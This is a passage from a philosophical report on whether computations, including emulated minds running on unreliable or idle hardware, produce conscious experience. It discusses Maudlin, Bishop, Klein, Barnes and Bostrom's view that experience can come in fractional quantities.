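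He also gives two cases in which a very small change disables the copies. In one, someone hangs a thin piece of metal between the gear teeth of each copy. The metal touches nothing, but the gears would jam if the wooden block came out. In the other, the chains slowly rust over many runs until they would break if pulled. Nothing else happens when a chain passes that point, yet a computationalist has to say that the toothache disappears.

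The rusty chain is the closest Maudlin comes to faulty hardware. It is a permanent fault that stays dormant for the whole run, like the AND gate that would have carried wrongly if anyone had pressed "hold". Maudlin also describes a similar fault in a brain. Researchers make two complete recordings of someone's neurons that match exactly, but between the recordings a connection that played no part in either has broken. He thinks the researchers should conclude that the person had the same experience both times. A computationalist has to allow that the person may have been unconscious the second time.

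Maudlin admits that Olympia is a very unusual machine. One set of parts carries out the entire run and another supplies all the responses that the run never needs, so it is easy to remove the second set without disturbing the first. In an ordinary computer, the same gates do both jobs.

### Bishop's robots

Bishop (2002), in *Counterfactuals cannot count*, gives an argument that does not need separate idle machinery. He imagines a robot, R1, whose program copies the functional organisation of a conscious system in as much detail as Chalmers requires. The robot looks at a red square for a fixed period and repeatedly reports its colour. Because its input is fixed in advance, the program takes one path through its possible branches.

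Bishop then finds a point in the run where the program could have branched and deletes the branch it did not take, so that a step that depended on the input now happens regardless of it. He repeats this until no branches remain. The result behaves like a second robot, R2, which goes through one fixed sequence of states. In the two-bit counter, for example, we can take a run of four counts and delete the four unused "hold" rules one at a time, until the device counts up at every step whatever anyone presses.

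If R2 has no experience of red, then the experience must fade or stop somewhere between R1 and R2. But each robot in the series differs from the one before only in lacking a sequence of states that neither robot enters. Bishop finds it implausible that deleting those states could affect what the robot sees, and concludes that R1 and R2 have the same experience.

He adapted this from Chalmers's argument that gradually replacing someone's neurons with silicon copies would not make their experience fade. According to Bishop, Chalmers objected that silicon copies preserve the brain's organisation, while R2 has lost all sensitivity to its input and "merely acts like a clockwork toy". Bishop replies by imagining a fault between R1's camera and its frame store, the memory that holds the current image, that leaves the frame store permanently showing a red square. R1 now reports red whatever is in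 front of it, but its program is unchanged and reads the same numbers as before, so its experience should be the same too.

The damaged camera only partly answers the objection. It cuts the program off from the world but leaves the program's branches in place, so R1 would still have responded differently if its frame store had held a blue square. Chalmers can say that this internal sensitivity is what matters. Bishop's case therefore rests on deleting the program's unused branches one by one. A computationalist could reply that the experience fades slightly with each deletion, but would then have to explain how it fades while the robot's actual processing, including its reports of bright red, stays exactly the same.

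### Replaying a brain

The neuroscientists Gidon, Aru and Larkum (2022) raise a similar problem in *Does brain activity cause consciousness?* They imagine recording every neuron in a participant's brain while she sees a green light and presses a button to report it. They then alter the brain in stages. First, electrodes make each neuron repeat its recorded firing, regardless of input from other neurons. Next, light-sensitive receptors block all the connections between neurons, which doesn't change the firing because the electrodes already control it. Finally, surgeons remove the visual cortex and play the recording into it separately. If the participant still sees green after this, more cuts should not matter, and a brain scattered across the world as single neurons would see green too.

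This is easy to resist at the first stage. The neurons fire as before, but the electrodes now make them fire, so anyone who thinks experience depends on neurons affecting one another can say that the participant sees nothing.

In *Counterfactuals, Computation, and Consciousness*, Muhlestein (2013) had already described a replay that leaves those effects in place. He imagines an emulation of a man called Woody on a huge grid of identical cells. Each cell has a lamp, detectors that register its neighbours' lamps, and a logic unit that computes whether its own lamp should be on next. The experimenters film the grid while Woody smells a rose, reset it, and run it again with the film projected onto it, exactly aligned. Every logic unit still computes its next state from its neighbours. But where the film shows a lamp as on, the cell can no longer signal "off", so the grid could not respond properly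 to any other input.

If counterfactual robustness is necessary for experience, Woody's experience should stop when the projector comes on. It should return if the experimenters add a device that would switch the projector off as soon as the input changed, even though the device never acts. Muhlestein notes that the experimenters could instead promise to switch it off, and then Woody's consciousness would depend on whether they would keep their word.

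In *Does neural computation feel like something?* (2025), Gidon, Aru and Larkum simulated a replay that can run without changing the neurons' activity. Their network has five model neurons and two input nodes. A green light activates both nodes and makes all five neurons fire, while a red or blue light activates only one node and makes one neuron fire. They recorded the green response and replayed it through a simulated voltage clamp, a device that compares a neuron's voltage with a target and injects current to correct any difference. With a red light, the clamp supplied the missing input and all five neurons fired as if the light were green. With a green light, it injected no current because the neurons' voltages already matched the recording.

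In the green case the neurons affect one another normally, but the network could not have responded to any other colour. Gidon and colleagues call the clamp a "counterfactual eraser". They conclude that a computationalist must accept that doing nothing to a brain can change its experience.

The simulation shows that the set-up is coherent, but it is not evidence about experience, because a device that corrects differences will obviously stay idle when there are none. The case also works better for computers than for brains, which are noisy. The paper says that a clamp in living tissue would have to cancel the current noise and restore the recorded noise, so it would work constantly. In a deterministic emulation, it could be completely idle.

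The clamp also reduces the network's robustness across inputs while increasing its reliability on the input it has, two properties that are easy to confuse. The network can no longer respond to other colours, but the clamp would correct any random error in its response to green.

### The error rate on a lucky run

Maudlin, Bishop, and Gidon and colleagues do not discuss error rates, so the argument in the next few paragraphs is this report's extension of theirs. Suppose a perfect machine and one whose gates have an error rate of 0.01 run the same program on the same input for 100 gate operations. On the roughly 37% of its runs that contain no error, the unreliable machine differs from the perfect one only in that its gates could have failed. If unrealised possibilities are irrelevant to experience, the two machines have the same experience, and the same amount of it, on those runs.

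At an error rate of 0.1, only about one run in 38,000 would be free of errors, but the experience on that run would be no smaller. The error rate affects how often error-free runs occur but not what they are like.

This argument differs from Maudlin's because he and Bishop discuss what a machine would have done with a different input, whereas an error rate concerns what it might have done with the input it had. One could say that the chance of a transition is part of how the machine actually made it. On that view, a gate with a 99% chance of giving the right output produced it in a slightly weaker way than a gate that was certain to.

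The two machines may also differ in what actually happens. Gates are often unreliable because their voltages fluctuate, and the voltages fluctuate on lucky runs too, without ever crossing the threshold between 0 and 1. Since the physical activity then differs, Maudlin's supervenience thesis does not imply that the experience is the same. To reach that conclusion, a computationalist can add the premise that only the computation matters, which makes voltage differences within the range for a 1 irrelevant.

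We can avoid the second difficulty by moving the source of the errors outside the gate. Suppose the gate is perfect, but a hammer and a random number generator sit beside it. At each step the generator picks a number from 1 to 100, and if it picks 1, the hammer hits the gate and makes its output wrong. The error rate is 0.01. If the generator never picks 1 during a run, the hammer never moves, much like the piece of metal between Klara's gears. Anyone who discounts the experience for the error rate itself has to say that a motionless hammer reduces it. If they say that noise in the gate reduces it but the hammer does not, then two machines with the same error rate get different discounts, so the error rate isn't what determines the discount.

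On the view that only the actual run matters, the target computation has no special role when a run contains errors, because what the engineers meant the machine to do is not part of the run. The mind is whatever mind the actual trace gives rise to. If an emulated mouse's hardware runs without error in half of its seconds, the mouse has its full experience in those seconds. The other seconds usually contain one or two errors and presumably produce a very similar experience, but justifying that claim requires a theory of how experience varies with the trace.

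Bruno Marchal does apply this kind of argument to broken parts. In posts to an online discussion group, Marchal (2008) imagines that Alice, who has an artificial brain, is taking an exam when one of her logic gates fails to send a signal to the next. By chance, a particle from a cosmic explosion triggers the next gate at the right time. He then supposes that all her gates are broken throughout the exam and that particles supply every missing signal. She passes, and he asks whether she was conscious while taking it.

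To show that the luck is not essential, Marchal replaces the particles with a film of Alice's earlier brain activity, projected onto the broken gates. Muhlestein credits this idea as an inspiration for his own. Alice's case is harder than the hammer's because her parts actually malfunction. In the same discussion, Russell Standish thought that the argument worked as long as the gates that produce her outputs were intact, but that breaking those too would make a difference.

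### Which claim to give up

A computationalist can keep counterfactual robustness and accept that idle parts matter to experience. Chalmers's definition of implementation leads to this view, and Ron Chrisley defended a version of it against Bishop in a 2006 conference talk, *Counterfactual computational vehicles of consciousness*. Muhlestein describes this approach as a search for a physical difference between the machines that could explain the difference in experience. Muhlestein replies that there are always physical differences, such as brighter lamps or a slower clock, and that computationalists normally regard them as irrelevant.

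*Intrinsic Computational Functionalism and Simulated Consciousness* (2026) proposes a compromise. Roughly, a system's ability to respond to other inputs counts only if it belongs to parts involved in the actual run. Adding Olympia's frozen copies to the armature then changes nothing. A recording fails because it cannot respond to other inputs. Ma and Kanai similarly point out that changing a replay's intermediate states would not have the effects it would have in the original system. Maudlin ends his paper with a similar suggestion, that the physical activity itself should support the responses to other inputs.

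If we apply the compromise to faulty parts, the hammer would not count, but noise in a working gate might. The AND gate that carries wrongly on "hold" would also count, since it is active at every step even though the run never triggers its fault. It is hard to say what counts as idle. A circuit for recognising tunes may do nothing for a second and then become active, so whether it belongs to the system could depend on how long a period we consider.

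Integrated information theory ties consciousness to a system's causal structure, not to the computation it performs, and implies that idle devices matter. As Gidon and colleagues explain, its measure of consciousness depends on the probabilities of transitions between all the system's possible states. By that measure, the clamp greatly reduces a network's consciousness even when it injects no current. The theory's supporters do not find this paradoxical, because the clamp has changed what the system is. An error rate would presumably affect the measure even on runs where no error occurs, because it changes the transition probabilities.

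Another option is to drop counterfactual robustness and accept that the trace is enough. *Conscious Computations* (Hardcastle 1993), a reply to Maudlin, comes close to this. It compares consciousness with multiplication. Suppose a machine built like Olympia can multiply any two numbers, but in this run one of them is always zero. Its extra parts never move, yet without them we could not say that it was running a multiplication program rather than just giving a constant output. Nobody concludes from this that a computational theory of multiplication is impossible.

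According to Hardcastle, performing a particular calculation depends only on what physically happens at the time, while running a program also depends on what would have happened in other circumstances. She thinks the same applies to minds. Having a particular experience depends on the actual activity, while being a conscious system also requires the ability to have other experiences. So on her view the bare armature has the toothache, although it is not a conscious system. If the wind briefly blew the leaves in her garden into a pattern that matched her brain state on waking, the leaves would briefly have her experience. On this account, an unreliable machine on a lucky run has the whole experience, and its unreliability affects at most whether we should call it a conscious system.

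Muhlestein objects that the comparison assumes what it needs to prove. Everyone agrees that multiplying 6 by 7 gives 42, just as everyone agrees that a good emulation would behave as if it were conscious. The dispute is about whether the emulation would also have an experience, and nothing in multiplication corresponds to that.

The larger problem with accepting the trace is that Putnam's rock argument applies again. Bishop concludes that if R1 has experiences, then so does any physical system that passes through a series of distinct states. Chalmers's automata with many components do not prevent this once we drop counterfactual robustness. If we divide a rock into 1,000 regions whose states never repeat, we can map each region's state at each moment onto the value of the matching component at that moment. The rock then goes through the required trace. This extends Putnam's method to Chalmers's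 automata. To block it, a defender of the trace must limit which mappings are allowed, and Chalmers doubted that anyone could draw such a limit objectively.

Bartlett (2012), in *Computational Theories of Conscious Experience*, presents a dilemma for computationalism. If computing does not require sensitivity to inputs, rocks and pails of water can perform computations that might be enough for a mind. If it does require this, computationalism conflicts with the intuition that experience depends on physical activity. Bartlett argues that Klein's proposal for avoiding both results fails.

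Maudlin, Bishop and Muhlestein all conclude that computationalism should be rejected. Maudlin rejects the claim that running the program is enough for consciousness, but he does not think this shows that minds must be biological. He leaves open that a brain made of silicon or water pipes could be conscious if its parts affected one another in the same pattern as neurons do, and that having the right computational structure is necessary. Muhlestein points out that the practical stakes would be high, because an emulation could pass every test of consciousness without being conscious.

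Rejecting computationalism does not necessarily restore the case for discounting a machine's experience because it might have made errors. If experience depends on the pattern of actual causes, as Maudlin suggests it might, then a machine that ran without errors beside a motionless hammer went through the same causal process as a machine with no hammer. If experience depends on living tissue, neither machine has any experience.

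## The view that the parts must have worked as they were built to

If only the trace matters, it makes no difference how a machine produced it. Marchal's Alice, whose broken gates get all their signals from stray particles, would then have the same mind during her exam as she would with working gates. Someone who agrees that unused branches of a program are irrelevant to experience can still find this hard to accept, because none of Alice's gates worked as it was built to.

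According to a middle position, a run implements a computation when the components' dispositions produced it. A disposition is a component's built-in tendency to respond in a certain way to a certain input. An AND gate is disposed to output 1 when both its inputs are 1, and it exercises this disposition when two 1s cause it to output 1. "Built-in" refers to the component's physical make-up, not anyone's plans. If a factory tries to make an OR gate but makes a perfect AND gate by mistake, a machine that needs an AND gate can use it.

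### Barnes on the causes of a computation

The position comes from replies to Maudlin. Barnes (1991), in *The Causal History of Computational Activity*, argues that in a genuine computation, the computed input must be an active cause of the computational activity. He concludes that Olympia does not meet this condition and that a computational theory of consciousness therefore remains possible.

When Klara reaches a trough, she checks whether it holds water, and what she does next depends on what she finds. When Olympia's armature reaches the same trough, the armature empties it because a builder put a rod there before the run began. The water has no influence on what the armature does. The frozen copies of Klara never move on the original tape, so they cannot provide that influence.

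If Barnes is right, Olympia does not run the program on the original tape, with or without the copies. Then Maudlin's three claims no longer conflict, because a computationalist doesn't have to say that connecting the copies produces a toothache. Maudlin assumed that being programmed is "nothing over and above" having the right dispositions, whether or not the machine uses them.

The floats are the weak point of this reply because they would stop the armature if the water were at the wrong level. So the water permits the armature to continue, although it doesn't push it. If permitting counts as causing, the input does cause Olympia's activity, and Maudlin's problem returns. Barnes's requirement that the cause be active seems to exclude this, but the requirement then depends on a general distinction between producing an event and merely failing to prevent it.

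Maudlin and Barnes agree that actual causes matter, though they reach different conclusions. Maudlin discusses a story by Arnold Zuboff in which someone cuts the connections between a brain's neurons and fits each neuron with a cartridge that fires it at the right moment. He says a computationalist can dismiss this case, since each neuron now fires regardless of what the others do. He adds that Olympia shows the need for active causal connections as well as the right counterfactuals. Maudlin takes this as a reason to reject computationalism, while Barnes makes active causal connections part of what computing is.

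The condition also provides a reply to Bishop, who wrote a decade later. Bishop claims that deleting a robot's unused branches removes only states the robot never enters. But each deletion also replaces a step that the input caused with one that happens regardless of the input. This changes what causes the steps the robot does take, and in Bishop's last robot the input causes none of them.

The same condition deals with Putnam's rock more easily than the trace view can. We could label the position of each of 1,000 clocks at each moment with the value that the matching component of an emulation would have. The clocks would then dependably go through the right trace, but no clock would respond to another, whereas in the emulation each component's new value depends on the values of others. The clocks therefore do not run the emulation's program, and we can conclude this without appealing to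 inputs that never arrived.

### Klein's dispositional account

Klein (2008), in *Dispositional implementation solves the superfluous structure problem*, starts from the idea that consciousness depends on activity, while computation seems to depend on structure, including structure that does nothing during the run. On his dispositional theory, computational activity depends entirely on changes in the intrinsic properties of the material that implements the computation, meaning the properties it has regardless of its surroundings. Since the inactive structure is not needed, a system can implement a program "running on some but not all possible inputs".

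Dispositions differ from counterfactuals because surroundings can make a counterfactual false without changing the disposition. A wine glass packed in foam would not break if someone dropped it, but it is still fragile. Many of the puzzles about idle parts have the same form. The motionless hammer does not change the tendencies of the gate beside it, and the idle voltage clamp that Gidon and colleagues describe does not change those of the neurons. On the dispositional account, neither device affects the computation until it acts. (Klein wrote long before the clamp paper, so this is an extension of his account.)

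Klein's account also differs from Chalmers's on dormant permanent faults, such as the AND gate that wrongly produces a carry on "hold" when the low bit is 1. On Klein's account, a counter with this gate can still run the counter's program during four counts, because those are among the inputs the machine handles properly.

That is a sensible result, but the broken gate shows how little of a part's function can be left. Its output now always equals the low bit, so a plain wire could replace it. Whether the wire exercises the right disposition depends on how we count dispositions. If an AND gate has a single disposition, to compute AND, the wire lacks it. If the gate has a separate disposition for each of its four possible pairs of inputs, the wire has three of them, including the two that a run of four counts requires. Bartlett's dilemma also arises here in a milder form. A device that follows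 a program on nearly all inputs is clearly still running it, but if one input were enough, a device that ignores its input would be running it too.

Ordinary computers make this less worrying than it sounds. A machine with 1,000 bits of memory visits almost none of its possible states, but each of its two-input gates has only four possible pairs of inputs. If these come up equally often and independently, the chance that a gate misses at least one of them in 100 steps is about one in a trillion. So in a normal run, nearly every gate exercises all its dispositions. Olympia is peculiar because a separate rod or barrier handles each step and nothing has to respond to different inputs at different times.

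In *Olympia and Other O-Machines* (2015), Klein later moved Olympia into the category of Turing's O-machines, along with other machines that merely reproduce a pre-programmed series of changes. He argues that she still computes. An O-machine is a Turing machine that can also consult an "oracle", which supplies answers the machine doesn't work out itself. Klein bases this classification on where one could intervene in a machine's basic operations. Even if Olympia would behave like a Turing machine on other tapes, he says, her case does not threaten arguments about the minds of Turing machines.

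Klein (2019), in *Computation, consciousness, and "Computation and consciousness"*, distinguishes Maudlin's argument from Putnam's. Maudlin doesn't need the claim that every complex object runs every program, and he presupposes that suitable counterfactual requirements rule it out. But Maudlin takes computationalism narrowly, as the claim that some Turing machine can be conscious. Klein defines it more broadly, as the claim that being the right kind of computer is enough for consciousness, so the machine's architecture can matter as well as its program.

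### A reliable core and a chance device

Bostrom applied an earlier version of Klein's account, from 2004, to unreliable hardware. He models an unreliable gate as a perfectly reliable core that a chance device sometimes disables. While the device is on, it sets the output at random, without regard to what the core would have done, and we can say that the gate has malfunctioned. He then distinguishes two kinds of lucky run:

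- In case 2b(i), no component malfunctions during the run.
- In case 2b(ii), some components malfunction but happen to give the outputs they would have given anyway.

Bostrom says that, by Klein's standard, we may judge that the machine implemented the target computation in case 2b(i), because its parts had the required dispositions and the run activated them. In case 2b(ii), the chance devices had switched off some of those dispositions, so a chance process only mimicked the computation.

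This verdict avoids the trouble with thresholds, since turning up a machine's error rate during a second in which no core fails changes nothing about the computation. It also fits Maudlin's principle that the same physical activity gives the same experience, because a chance device switching on is physical activity, unlike a chain that rusts without ever being pulled.

One objection to this view is that if an emulated person's experience stopped, she could never find out. When a disabled gate gives the right output by accident, every other gate receives the same signal it would have received from a working one. Her memories and reports would be the same whether the cores had worked or the coins had happened to give the right outputs. Chalmers used a similar point to argue that a silicon copy of a circuit would preserve experience. A defender of the middle position can answer that a lucky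 coin, unlike the silicon copy, does not preserve the causal pattern.

### How many right outputs are accidents

Bostrom's gate with a 5% malfunction rate gives the right output 97.5% of the time if a fair coin sets its output whenever the core is off. The calculations that follow are illustrations and do not come from the literature. Of every 975 right outputs, about 950 (about 97.4%) come from a working core, and the other 25 (one in 39) are right by chance.

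The chance that n right outputs in a row include no accident is (38/39)ⁿ, which soon becomes tiny:

| Right outputs in a row | Chance of getting them | Accidents expected among them | Chance that none was an accident |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.78 | 0.26 | 0.77 |
| 100 | 0.08 | 2.6 | 0.07 |
| 1,000 | 1 × 10⁻¹¹ | 26 | 5 × 10⁻¹² |

After 27 right outputs, it is more likely than not that at least one was an accident. After 1,000, the chance that no core ever failed is about 5 in a trillion. On hardware this unreliable, almost every long lucky run belongs to case 2b(ii), so the trace view and the middle position disagree about nearly all of them.

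The second and last columns of the table are similar because each malfunction is assumed to produce a single random bit, which is as likely to be right as wrong, so accidents are about as common as errors. On hardware good enough to make error-free runs common, most of those runs contain no accidents either. For example, if an emulated mouse's hardware had an even chance of running for a second without error, there would also be about an even chance that no part had malfunctioned during an error-free second. If a malfunction instead replaced a whole 64-bit number with a random one, the result would almost never be right by accident.

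The kind of fault matters too. Imagine a second gate with a chance device that switches on 2.5% of the time and, when on, always reverses the core's output. This gate is also right 97.5% of the time for every input, so its behaviour has the same probabilities as the coin gate's. But its malfunctions never give the right output, so all of its lucky runs belong to case 2b(i). On the middle position, every lucky run of the reversing gate would therefore contain a whole computation, but almost no long lucky run of the coin gate would. Bostrom's model excludes the reversing gate because its output while disabled depends on the core's function, and he doesn't claim that his model fits all unreliability. Real hardware may well include such faults, as when a particle flips a stored bit.

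### What one accident spoils

Bostrom does not say how much of the computation a single accident cancels. The strictest answer, that it cancels the whole run, is hard to defend. If a core fails at step 900 of 1,000, any pain felt during the first 899 steps is already over, and it would be strange if a coin toss could undo it afterwards. The strict answer also applies to malfunctions that give wrong outputs, so one failed gate would end an emulated mind, even though a single wrong bit would usually make very little difference to what the emulation does.

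Perhaps only the part of the run that depends on the accident is lost. Suppose the counter goes through four counts from 00, and at the second step its AND gate is disabled but outputs the correct carry by accident. That carry sets the high bit, and each later value of the high bit depends on the one before, so the accident affects the high-bit XOR gate at steps two, three and four. Counting the AND gate's accidental output, four of the run's 12 gate operations are tainted. The low bit never uses the carry, and the other eight operations are sound.

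In a highly connected machine, dependence spreads much faster. If each output feeds two new gates, a single accident reaches a billion gates after 30 steps. Almost everything later in an emulated second could then depend on one early accident, so this answer comes close to the strict one.

Dependence on an accident probably should not count against a gate. The high-bit XOR gate received a carry of 1, and its core responded correctly. If we ask only whether each part exercised its own disposition, as Klein's account suggests, 11 of the 12 operations are sound and the accident is the only exception. Barnes's condition also depends on what happened before a part operated. If a bit passes down a chain of 1,000 copying gates and the 500th sets its output by a coin toss that happens to give the right value, the original bit has no influence on the second half of the chain. On Barnes's account,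 those later gates are not computing anything from the original input, even though each works perfectly. In a network with many paths, the input could still reach the later gates by other routes.

Counting only the accidents seems the most reasonable of these answers, and it means that the typical lucky run of 1,000 outputs is about 97.4% sound. But it brings back the problem of thresholds, because the share of accidents could be anything from zero to 100%, as with Alice in her exam, and there is no obvious point at which the program stops running. We also can't easily say that the emulated person loses 2.6% of what she experiences. Losing her visual circuits might remove her sight, but accidents scattered at random over millions of gates do not correspond to any particular part of an experience.

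### When there is no core to disable

All of this assumes that there is a fact about whether the core was working. But a gate's disposition could itself be probabilistic, the case Bostrom calls 2b(iii). Such a gate might tend to give the right output with probability 0.99, without any hidden switch that determines whether it works or fails. When it gives a right output, we have no malfunction to look for.

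We can always describe such a gate as if it had a core, but more than one description fits. A fair coin might replace the core 2% of the time, or a reversing device might take over 1% of the time. There might also be no core, only a biased coin that always decides the output and is right 99% of the time. All three descriptions give the same probabilities for every input. But among 1,000 right outputs, the first implies that about 10 were right by accident, the second none, and the third all 1,000. If nothing inside the gate makes one description true and the others false, then the number of accidents is not a fact about the run.

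A defender of the middle position could insist that only a deterministic disposition counts. Then no machine made of such gates ever runs the target computation, however rarely they err. Or the defender could count the probabilistic disposition, which the gate exercises on every step, whether its output is right or wrong. But a gate that is right half the time also exercises its disposition on every step, and its output is no more reliable than a coin flip.

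## The view that experience comes in fractions: Bostrom's argument

If a gate has only a probabilistic disposition to give the right output, we can't separate the outputs it got right by working properly from those it got right by luck. A machine built from such gates may still go through the whole target trace, and it is then hard to say either that it ran the program or that it didn't. Bostrom concludes that it produces a fraction of an experience. To explain what it would be a fraction of, he begins with exactly duplicated brains.

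### Two identical brains

Bostrom considers two brains that match atom for atom, each of which would have a certain experience if the other did not exist. On the view he calls Duplication, the pair has two experiences that feel exactly alike. On the opposing view, Unification, there is only one experience, and both brains underlie it. Neither view settles how many persons there are, since one person might have two identical experiences at once.

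Both sides agree on every physical fact, so a physicalist may suspect that they disagree only about words. Bostrom answers that the choice between the two views matters for ethics and for evidence, and that these consequences are part of what Duplication means.

The ethical argument concerns someone about to copy a brain in severe pain. If Unification is true, the copy adds no pain, so the pain is no reason not to make it. Bostrom finds this far-fetched, and he thinks Unification has even less plausible implications if the universe is infinite. He says that cosmological data suggest it is, and that random processes have some chance of producing a brain in any given state. Every possible brain state would then occur somewhere, with probability one, whatever we do. On Unification, nobody could ever cause a pain, because that exact pain would exist anyway.

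The argument about evidence starts from the same infinite universe, in which every possible observation, including the wrong ones, occurs somewhere. Suppose that the cosmic background radiation has a temperature of either 2.7 K or 3.1 K and, to use an illustrative figure, that one observer in a thousand gets the wrong reading. On Duplication, readings of 2.7 K are 999 times as common if the true temperature is 2.7 K as if it is 3.1 K, so getting one is good evidence for 2.7 K. On Unification, each precisely specified experience exists once, however many observers have it. There are then equally many experiences of reading 2.7 K whichever temperature is correct, so having one is not evidence for either.

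These arguments show that Unification has consequences few people would accept, but they do not explain why a second brain should bring a second experience. An infinite universe also causes some trouble for Duplication, because if infinitely many pains of a kind already exist, one more does not increase the total. But on Duplication, hurting someone at least creates a pain that would not otherwise have existed.

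Unification also makes whether a person's brain produces experience depend on the brains of distant strangers. Someone's brain might begin to produce experience at 10:32 one evening, when it first enters a state that no other brain has ever been in, and stop two minutes later. The only philosopher Bostrom found who defended Unification was Arnold Zuboff, who imagines two identical brains at opposite ends of an operating table. Surgeons gradually swap their parts until all the matter has changed places. Zuboff argues that if you are one of these brains, you never move at any single step, yet you end up at the other end of the table, so you must have been at both ends all along. Bostrom replies that this is a puzzle about personal identity, and that at every stage there are two lumps of brain matter, each with its own experience.

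### Where one mind becomes two

If two computers running the same mind have two experiences, we can ask when the second experience appears as one computer turns into two. Bostrom imagines a deterministic computer made of copper wires that runs both a mind and the virtual world it lives in. He divides each wire in four steps:

1. Current flows along the wire as the program runs.
2. We imagine a plane that runs lengthwise through the wire, and assume that no current crosses it.
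3. We put a thin insulating sheet where the imaginary plane was.
4. We cut through the sheet and move the two halves far apart, adjusting the power supply so that each has the original current and voltage.

Treating every gate and memory register the same way produces two computers running the same program. Imagining a plane changes nothing, and the last step only moves apart two conductors that were already independent. So the second experience must appear when the sheet is inserted.

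No current crosses the middle of the wire before or after the sheet goes in, but the sheet changes what would happen in other circumstances. Without the sheet, if something blocked the upper half of the wire, current would flow around the blockage through the lower half. With the sheet in place it can't, and each half would respond separately to its own input. Bostrom concludes that something like counterfactual dependence helps determine how many minds there are. He adds that Klein's account gives the same result, since the two halves do not have separate dispositions to conduct or block a signal until the sheet separates them.

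This puts Duplication in conflict with the view that only the actual run matters. On that view the sheet is idle, like the metal hanging between Klara's gears, and cannot create an experience. Someone who holds both views would have to say that the undivided wire already contained two experiences. Since the sheet could have gone anywhere, and others could have been added beside it, the wire would contain as many experiences as there are ways to slice it into working strands. A computer with thick wires would then have more experiences than one with thin wires. Bostrom does not discuss this combination of views, but it gives anyone who accepts Duplication a reason to think that counterfactuals or dispositions matter.

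The Slicing Problem, a thought experiment from 2022, applies a reversible version of the same operation to a computer whose signals are streams of water. In its AND gate, two streams collide and fall into a cup that feeds the output, while a single stream shoots past the cup and drains away. A thin sheet can slide down the middle of every pipe and gate, so that each half carries out the whole computation with half the water, and dye in one half never reaches the other. If each running copy has its own experience, pushing the sheet in creates a second mind and pulling it out removes one, although the amount of water stays the same. Someone who says that there is still only one mind avoids this conclusion until the two halves begin to differ. A second mind might then appear at the smallest difference or at some threshold, or the other half might contribute a growing fraction of an experience.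 The Slicing Problem mainly troubles computationalists who expect the amount of experience to increase with the amount of physical material. Those without that expectation can accept that moving the sheet adds or removes a mind.

### Splitting by degrees

In what Bostrom calls Case 1, we insulate only part of the computer, but perfectly, and leave the rest undivided. If we split a single gate into two parallel gates whose outputs rejoin immediately, no experience doubles, because a single gate's computation is far too simple to produce one. As the doubled stretch of circuitry grows and stays separate for longer, it eventually becomes large enough that it would produce some experience on its own, and a fragment of the original experience then exists twice. For example, an emulated person's view of a garden might exist in two copies while the sound of the birds exists in one. The number of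 copies of each fragment is still a whole number.

In Case 2, we insert a sheet everywhere that is at first too thin to block the current, then gradually thicken it. Bostrom models the imperfect sheet as a set of random devices, each of which lets a signal pass with probability P. At P = 1 the computer is undivided, and at P = 0 it is two computers. If each device is randomly set to pass or block signals before the run and stays that way throughout, this is Case 1 again, because some parts are insulated for the whole run and the others are not.

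The result is different if the devices keep choosing afresh. When P is high, signals keep crossing between the halves and the computer has one experience. But every device might, by coincidence, block its signal every time. To illustrate, with P at one half and only 100 choices in the whole run, the odds against this are about 10³⁰ to one. If it did happen, the two halves would have worked separately throughout, though nothing reliably kept them apart.

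One could say that there were two experiences because no signal crossed. But one could also say that implementing a computation takes some reliability, and that a sequence of accidents only mimics a computation. Reliability comes in degrees, so the number of experiences might be fractional, and Bostrom asks whether there could be 1.78 of them. In Case 1, where the doubling is partial, one can ask which parts of the experience exist twice, whereas here every part is in the same position and the question is to what degree each exists a second time.

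Rejecting Duplication does not make the problem go away, because a single computer with unreliable parts raises it too.

### Parts that are only probably right

In case 2b(iii), the parts are inherently probabilistic, with no sound core that could fail. Bostrom's example is an AND gate that gives the correct output with probability 0.99 for each of the four possible pairs of inputs. Memory cells and even wires could be probabilistic in the same way.

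We can build a series of machines from such parts, each machine a little less reliable than the last, and look only at the runs in which every part happens to respond correctly. The figures below are illustrative and assume a program of 100 operations.

| Chance that a gate is right | Chance of a run without error | Place in the series |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | Deterministic: runs the program |
| 1 − 10⁻¹⁵ | Almost 1 | Close to deterministic: runs the program |
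| 0.99 | 0.37 | Intermediate |
| 0.75 | 3 × 10⁻¹³ | Intermediate |
| 0.5 | 8 × 10⁻³¹ | Pure noise: does not run the program |

All five machines pass through the same states on these runs. Bostrom counts machines close to the deterministic end as running the program because real computers run programs even though their parts are imperfect too. At the other end, each gate's output does not depend on its input, so he says the machine does not run the program even if it goes through all the right states.

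We cannot say that the machines in between produce a smaller and smaller part of the experience, as in Case 1, because there is no reason for one part to exist rather than another. Bostrom also thinks it implausible that an infinitesimal change at some exact level of reliability takes the machine from the entire experience to none. He concludes that the whole experience exists to a degree, and that this degree varies smoothly with the reliability of the parts. He considers calling it "intensity" but warns that the word is misleading, because an intense pain feels different from a mild one, whereas this difference in degree cannot be felt.

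Bostrom prefers the term "quantity". A moderately unreliable machine might produce 0.85 of a mind, and several computers running the same program can take the total above one. If the quantity of a pain falls from 1 unit to 0.3, the pain feels exactly the same, but he says there is less of it "in precisely the same sense" as when one person has the pain instead of two.

The 0.85 is supposed to be the amount of experience on this one successful run. It is not a probability, because the run has already happened and every gate gave the right output, so we are not waiting to learn whether a mind appeared. It is also not the share of runs that succeed, which would be almost zero for a long program.

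Bostrom's argument depends on his claims about both ends of the series. Someone who holds that only the actual run matters will reject his claim about the noisy end, because on that view the noisy machine has the whole experience whenever it goes through the right states. The argument for fractions therefore works only for people who already think that some connection between a part's input and its output is necessary. Barnes's requirement that the input be an active cause of the computation gives a reason to think so, since in pure noise no gate's input influences its output.

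### Unequal parts

Bostrom's gates are all equally reliable, and his claim that no fragment of the experience is better placed than another depends on this. Suppose that an emulated person's visual circuits use gates that are right 90% of the time, while all her other circuits are practically perfect. By Bostrom's reasoning, her visual experience should exist in a smaller quantity than her other experiences, perhaps 0.6 as against 1. (The example and its figures are illustrations.)

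It is unclear how to combine these quantities. There might be 0.6 of an experience of seeing and hearing, and 0.4 of an experience of hearing alone. But hearing alone feels different from doing both, so some of the experience would have changed in quality, and Bostrom's account was supposed to do without such changes. Alternatively, the least reliable part might set the quantity for the whole experience. A few bad gates that contribute to a faint itch would then reduce the quantity of her experience of everything she sees, hears and thinks.

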